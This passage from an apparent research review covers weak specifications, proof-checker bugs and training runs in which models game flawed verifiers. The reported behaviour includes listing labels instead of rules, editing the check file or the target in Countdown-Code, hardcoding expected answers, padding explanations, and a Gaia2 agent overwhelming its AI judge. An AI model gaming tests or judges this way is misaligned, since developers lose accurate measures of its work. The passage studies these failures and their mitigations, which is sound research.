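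Silva and colleagues' tool proves that a specification is strong by calling the function twice on the same input and using Dafny to show, from the postcondition alone, that the results agree. For the third row, both results must start with the smallest number in the input, continue with the smallest of the rest, and so on, so they must agree. The tool proves that a specification is weak by altering the program until it finds a version that still satisfies the specification but gives a different output on some input.

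### Whether the specification can ever be complete

The requirements in the third row fully determine the list that the function returns, and Dafny can confirm this, but people care about more than the returned list. A function that tries every ordering until it finds the sorted one also meets those requirements. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second the function could take 77 years. Dafny checks that the function eventually finishes, but not how soon. The postcondition also doesn't stop the function from printing the list to a log, which matters if the numbers are salaries.

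Each of these requirements can be written down once someone thinks of it, but the next one may involve the memory the function uses, the compiler or the chip. Real verified systems have such gaps. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a distributed system whose specification did not require it to execute each request exactly once. The code did so anyway. When researchers removed this safeguard with a small patch, the program still passed verification.

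A formal description of the world can also be wrong. *Algebraic World Model* deliberately put errors into the rules of a game, and neither Lean nor a simpler checker detected them, because the proofs followed correctly from the wrong rules.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can therefore do it for every text. People can still agree on what "sort" means, and in practice a specification is finished when nobody who depends on the program cares about the behaviour it leaves open. But an agent under pressure to pass may produce behaviour that the specification permits and that users would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

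### How often specifications are weak

Silva and colleagues classified the specifications of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 of them weak. That total overstates the problem, because for one benchmark a language model was asked to write a deliberately weak specification of each task as well as a strong one. The share of specifications labelled strong that were in fact weak is more informative. It was 70.2% among that benchmark's single-method files and about 10% in the other benchmark, where people had assigned the labels.

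One of the mislabelled specifications belonged to a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. That answer is wrong for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, which needs 462 more rungs.

Specifications written by hand also contain mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written reference specifications. They found errors in 80 of the references and defensible alternative readings of 13 more problems, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. CLEVER gives credit for a specification only if the agent proves it equivalent to the reference, so a faulty reference can lead it to reject a correct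 specification. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the agents judged valid for 159 problems, but proved equivalence for only 67.

When an agent writes both the program and the specification, acceptance may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short Python problems by first writing Dafny, using another group's prompts. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts on the HumanEval benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they would finish and avoid certain errors. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement.

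This wasn't necessarily cheating, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. Most of the programs probably worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the verification rate wasn't evidence of that.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. Even working programs often had questionable specifications. On the second set, only 41% of the verified programs that passed the hidden tests also passed further checks of their preconditions and postconditions.

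Agents rarely seem to write an empty specification as a trick. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models on Dafny with reinforcement learning, analysed 115 failures and found that 60 involved specifications that were too weak, while only four involved trivial ones. But models do take advantage of weak specifications written by somebody else. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked models for programs that satisfy given specifications, and inspected a small sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the paper considers correct behaviour. By the definitions used here, a trivial solution that misses the intent is an accepted error inside S.

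Faulty formal statements can also make agents look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, counting duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 defects, such as false statements and impossible assumptions. The researchers then corrected 20 defective problems. One AI prover solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals.

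Testing the specification can reveal some of these mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested model-written specifications on inputs that programming contestants wrote to break each other's solutions, and found that some accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. But *VerusEval* (2026) points out that such tests cover only sampled behaviour. A specification can therefore pass them and still be wrong on other inputs, like the sorting function with three tests.

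### Attacks on the checker

Some proof engineers argue that interactive theorem provers are not robust against an adversary. Colleagues who trust each other can rely on conventions, but an agent trained to get its proofs accepted may ignore them. The prover ACL2, for example, lets users vouch for their own code, which is enough to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean lets users extend the language, so malicious code can change what a theorem's statement means. Provers also have bugs. By early 2026, the public bug tracker for the prover Agda listed 74 closed and 9 open reports about proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

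Such flaws have already affected results in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions that let a proof-search command report success without the kernel properly checking the proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel had failed to check one part of a definition (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example. With the help of an AI system, they also found more kernel bugs, all of which nanoda caught.

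These cases support the warning, but they are faults in particular programs, which developers can fix for everyone. Lean's developers now plan for an adversary, and the Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the agent's proof in an isolated environment, then replays it through the kernel outside that environment and checks that it proves the trusted statement.

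This still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolation and the person who wrote the statement. The software can become more reliable with use, but every new task needs a new statement.

### Mathematics as the favourable case

Proof checkers are most useful when people already agree on the statement to be proved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists several milestones from that year. Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had already been proved. OpenAI settled a major open problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and published a Lean proof with the announcement.

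The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, more than anyone could reasonably read. The kernel checks the proof, so people only need to check the statement, which takes about two lines and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. A theorem also has no running time or side effects to specify, and any valid proof of it will do. A short program, by contrast, can have a specification longer than its code.

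Some statements are much harder to check. Xena discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also AI-generated, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof checker accepts the proof, since a false statement would have no proof. That evidence is weaker at ruling out a statement that is true but easier to prove than intended.

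Readers also need to check which theorem the Lean code proves. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

Even when the theorem in Lean matches the written one, the proofs may differ. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true inequality with a proof that factored a polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version differ in several steps. For example, one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. The theorem holds either way, but checking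 whether the written argument is correct still requires reading it.

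## Training experiments with verifiers flawed in a known way

The theory of the hacked share predicts when training against a flawed verifier makes an agent's work worse. To test this, researchers can train the same model twice and change only the verifier. If the two resulting models differ by more than chance would explain, the verifier is the cause. The researchers also need a true score that isn't used in training, so most of these experiments use tasks where a program can calculate exactly how good an answer is.

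### Rules about trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies models that list examples instead of finding the rule behind them, and its puzzles are about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, learns which trains go east, and has to state the rule. The paper gives a very small example:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. It goes east.
- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. It goes west.

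A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which repeats the labels. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both.

The paper's test keeps the model's answer and renames the objects in the puzzle. The trains become t1 and t2 and the cars c1 and c2, but the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. An answer that passes before the renaming but fails afterwards counts as a shortcut. Since the test needs only the final answer, it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It would miss a list that identified each eastbound train by its cars' colours and shapes, because those don't change.

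The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the paper's table adds up to 83). More effort also raised the share of the hardest puzzles that GPT-5-mini solved with a real rule, from 8% to 44%. Some shortcuts were disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, then listed the cars by name.

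These comparisons don't establish that RLVR caused the shortcuts. The models differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two versions of the open model Olmo 3 had also gone through RLVR and produced no shortcuts, while a later version with more RLVR produced 13.

The paired training runs are better evidence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles twice, once with the label-checking verifier and once with the renaming test, for about 500 steps each time. In the label-checking run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that the label score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the renaming-test run, the gap stayed near zero. It is fairly clear that training against the label-checking verifier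 caused the gap, but its size is uncertain because there was only one run per verifier.

### Random and systematic errors

Not every flaw has this effect. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. If errors are random, an answer's average reward is

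ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺. The remaining signal is the true reward multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which Rad and colleagues call J. While J is positive, random errors weaken the signal but don't change its direction. Systematic errors can change the direction, because some wrong answers then earn more than others.

Experiments with random errors mostly agree with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the verdicts for whole groups of answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, with up to 15% of groups flipped, the best validation reward stayed within two points of a clean run's. In another study they review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, versus 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was still positive.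 Random noise can also do lasting damage when the training budget is fixed, because a slower run may never catch up.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic false rejections also mostly caused delay. Qwen and Olmo improved at arithmetic even when the checker rejected every answer in English, once Qwen had learned to answer in Chinese and Olmo had learned to fool the language detector.

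Systematic false acceptances were worse, and the damage depended on the flaw. Accuracy was 85.6% under a clean checker, but it levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", and ended at 0.6% when the word was "python". Answers that began with "Certainly" usually still did the arithmetic properly, while answers with "python" contained code the model could not run, followed by an invented result.

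Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse answers containing the trigger truly are, on average, than the rest of their group. Triggers that were common at the start caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually caused a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

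The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one version of the experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer within a set distance of the right one, and training plateaued. When they had it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

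Using the exact checker on every tenth training step mostly rescued the runs that had plateaued, while the collapsing run needed it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

These results fit Gupta and Joshi's warning about false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. The warning is hard to apply in advance, because a developer may not know what the trigger is or whether the model will find it.

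### Selection error

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that would predict the damage before training. Their tasks involve access policies, which allow or block an AI agent's actions. A policy takes ten features of the situation as input, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check them all.

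The model receives a policy and its decision, and writes a short explanation. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. Suppose a policy blocks emails that send passwords to a public website. The tool, the passwords and the destination are a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such an email, and the user's role is irrelevant.

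The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason) and recall (the share of one such reason that the explanation covers), less penalties for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gave it full marks.

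To calculate selection error, the researchers take pairs of prepared explanations with different true scores. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse one, with a tie counting as half:

selection error = P(worse scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

Selection error is 0 for a verifier that always ranks answers correctly and 0.5 for a coin toss. Measuring it doesn't require training a model. It also suits GRPO, which compares answers within a group. A verifier that scores every answer 0.3 too low, for example, has a selection error of 0 and does no harm.

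Arunkumar and colleagues degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score on unseen policies was 0.731 at the start. Where the last column gives two scores, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
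| Sufficiency | Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with this probability | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outdated policy | One rule is missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
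| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier led the model to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the verifier's score on unseen policies ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Over the two runs, the number of cited features rose from five or six to about eight, while the explanations got shorter. A monitor for unusually long answers would have missed this padding. The recall-only verifier led to the same padding.

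Learning stalled under the outcome-only verifier. The model almost always named the right decision, so every explanation in a group got the same reward and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps.

The noise weakened the training signal. With ten features, misreading 15% of them corrupts about 80% of explanations. The same noise reduced the true score to 0.083 under a less stable training method that did not limit the size of updates, so the tolerance for random errors depends partly on the training method.

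The outdated policy, the coarse categories and the AI judge did little or no harm, since they mostly ranked explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to hack the AI judge, which scored the untrained model too generously. The judge's low selection error suggested that the model would not hack it, and the model did not.

Selection error doesn't fully predict how much damage a flawed verifier does. Noise at 30% had a much higher selection error than the sufficiency verifier but did about the same damage. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, after allowing for the steps with no signal, verifiers that scored too generously on average did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that scored too harshly. A generous verifier may reward a particular bad habit, which training can then reinforce.

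They repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and with a second model. Padding reappeared, and the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Generous verifiers again did more damage per unit. But compared with the exact verifier, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in the repeats, down from 0.218 in the original experiment. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference.

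Two predictions about the cause also failed. Damage did not rise steadily with the model's initial skill, and doubling the length of training did not make a weak model's explanations worse. An attempt to train on 14 real policies was inconclusive because the tasks were too easy. Developers can therefore use selection error to choose between verifiers, but they can't yet use it to predict how much damage a flaw will do.

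### Test suites with natural gaps

Planted flaws may be easier to exploit than the gaps in ordinary tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, had written about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems, rewarding it in one condition for passing the original tests and in the other for passing the extra ones. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, publicly fixing them before seeing the data.

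The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on problems not used in training, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to count a loss below 1.5 points as small.

Bad programs caused only part of the inflation. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the problem did not allow. The share judged wrong had been 69% under Zhang's first classification rules, but it fell as checks found more faults in the tests.

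Of the accepted programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang therefore thinks the weak tests let existing errors through and training didn't teach new ones. Repeats with two other small models gave similar results, and their failure rates didn't grow in separate, longer runs of 800 steps either. For one of the two, though, the longer runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

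This differs sharply from the result with "python". One possible reason is that the word earned a reward on every sum, while a wrong program passes only the tests for its own problem, so the model can't learn one trick and use it everywhere. Another, which the theory of Moya and colleagues allows for, is that training left the balance between hacks and correct work unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* tests the first explanation by keeping the false-acceptance rate fixed and varying how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer. It found that sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking, so the first explanation is too simple.

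Zhang's study also offers a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of such rewards. Repairing them would make the reported scores more accurate, though Zhang's results suggest it would do little to improve the ability of models this small.

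### Cheating learned from examples

A model may also tend to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the verifier the same and varied the model and its earlier training, so the experiment shows the effect of that training rather than the effect of a particular flaw.

In the task, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. It writes its answer in one file, and a program in a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the check always succeed. The training reward depends on the check, while a separate program that the model can't edit calculates the true score.

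When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the task, even though they could have used the same loophole.

Before reinforcement learning, they trained the six models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, which is a common way to filter such data. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them, though no one had asked it to. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their attempts. Some smaller models cheated less often, and Llama 3.1-8B almost never did.

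Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, which were fewer than 200 of more than 15,000, and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Without them, cheating stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78%. In further tests with smaller models and 2,000 examples, models started cheating sooner when a larger share of the examples showed cheating.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always replaced the check, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target.

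Some of this carried over to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Of Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, an AI monitor flagged 3% as cheating before any of this training and 38% after it. Here the model cheated mostly by writing the expected answers into its code. The monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with people's, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

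Prompts that forbade changes to the tests reduced cheating, but the stricter prompt also drove true success to zero. A penalty for cheating worked better, and in this task it only requires a program that detects when the model has changed a file it shouldn't. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the task with a set of examples, 10% of which contained cheating. Again, training on the check alone quickly led to cheating. Adding a reward for resembling the examples kept cheating rare and brought accuracy close to what training on the true score achieved.

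### Small models and artificial flaws

Most of the models in these training runs had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary gaps in tests are harmless when a model can read the tests, plan around them and practise for much longer. The results with GPT-5 models are mixed. GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts with more reasoning effort, but the larger GPT-5 produced four in 1,000 puzzles, while the smaller GPT-5-nano produced 368. A stronger model may be better at finding shortcuts but need them less often.

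Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used a Qwen model, so their results may not carry over to other models. Llama reacted differently in several experiments, cheating less after bad examples but collapsing sooner under random noise.

Experiments with planted flaws show what happens once a model finds an exploit, but not how often real verifiers contain flaws that a model can find. Egashira and colleagues chose the word "python" themselves, and Khalifa and colleagues gave their models permission to edit the tests. In practice, a verifier may have several flaws at once, and a cheat may take many steps instead of one.

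These experiments need an exact true score, which also limits the tasks they can use. If a program can score the work exactly, developers can usually train on that score and avoid the problem, so they rely on imperfect verifiers mainly where they have no such program, as with a research report or a large software project. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of the verifiers used for long tasks with tools, but no studies of the effects of training against them.

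## Training experiments with rubrics and AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the verifier for work that no program can score exactly, such as medical advice or a research report. The model may score the answer as a whole or check it against a rubric, a list of criteria for that task. Either way, the score is a proxy for quality, and training can raise it without improving the answers.

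### Optimising against a learned reward model

Developers first met this problem with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used its preferences to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

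The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in gold reward since the start of training, and KL is the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one. α and β are constants fitted to the data. α sets how fast the gold reward climbs early on, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain would peak at 1.8 when KL is about 20 and return to zero when KL is about 148.

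Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Optimising much beyond K = log M therefore brings no further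 gain and risks a loss. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with AI judges that score without reasoning first. The gold score again rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

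A rubric might seem harder to exploit than a single score, because it states what a good answer needs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and science questions. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. The reward is

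R = [ Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k|(1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The answer should say to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight (weight 5) and recommend rest (weight 3), but not recommend an unproven remedy (weight −2). An answer that only recommends rest scores (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. If the judge wrongly credits it with the advice about the doctor, it scores 1.

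Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each of two subjects, medicine and science. They checked both judges against a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

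### The exploitation rate

When a judge's score rises, the model may be improving, exploiting the judge, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, they calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

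If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 9 of them, the rate is 45%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in medicine was about the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each setting had only one training run, however.

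A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that exploitation is growing. Answers vary between checkpoints, so some criteria gain credit by luck, and these make up more of the new credit once real improvement stops. But luck would not explain why, under the weak judge, the judge's own score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Results on an outside test, HealthBench, are also consistent with exploitation. On this set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

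Because the panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The weak judge's score did not indicate when to stop. But the method can't detect a bad rubric, because it treats the answers written with the rubric as the target.

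### Three ways judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three failure modes. The examples here are invented.

| Failure mode | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Recommends rest and ice | "Rest the ankle for two days." |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | States that the ankle may be broken if it can't bear weight | "If you can't stand on it, get an X-ray." |
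| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Recommends an elastic bandage | "Put a rigid splint on it." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Language models also sorted the errors into types, so the exact proportions depend on how those models distinguished one type from another.

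### Hacking the rubric with a strong judge

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the original model. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

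| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Listing every way an answer might mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

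The weak judge had blind spots, but here the specification itself was incomplete, so even a perfect judge would have rewarded the longer answers. The size of the reversal is less certain because the prompt for judging without the rubric included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and mark down long lists with errors, which may have favoured the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

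*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to scoring answers with a weighted sum of criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the most important advice by mentioning several easy things. The researchers tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

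They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the same training criteria were grouped, and the model got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, the physician-written score ended at 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, leaving that score at 27.1.

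So the way a reward combines criteria matters, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. A version with a single group, and so nothing to add up, reached only 36.9, far below the untrained model. Missing criteria may well explain some of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed.

Developers can also try to repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does, or leave out random criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study when hacking begins.

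### The exploit in Gaia2

An agent can also confuse the judge. *Gaia2* sets tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, ignoring those that change nothing. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while an AI judge compares free text. In search tasks, the only action the verifier checks is the message that gives the user the answer, so the verdict depends mostly on the AI judge.

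During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill this message with code that overwhelmed the judge. The judge accepted one message that contained a tangle of conditional statements and no answer. The researchers added a style check that was the same for every task, and it prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments.

The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model that judged each run by itself. But a judge that does well on ordinary answers may still fail when a model trains against it. Two of the judges that Liu and colleagues trained agreed almost equally well with the gold judge. One scored answers directly and reached 87.8 out of 100, and the other reasoned first and reached 85.9. Training against the first made the gold judge's scores collapse, while training against the second raised them. The AI judge in the access-policy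 study caused no hacking, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited.

### Whether a panel can stand in for the truth

The results of Mahmoud and colleagues depend on their panel, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth. They compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on failures. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the experts' labels support the ranking of the two judges.

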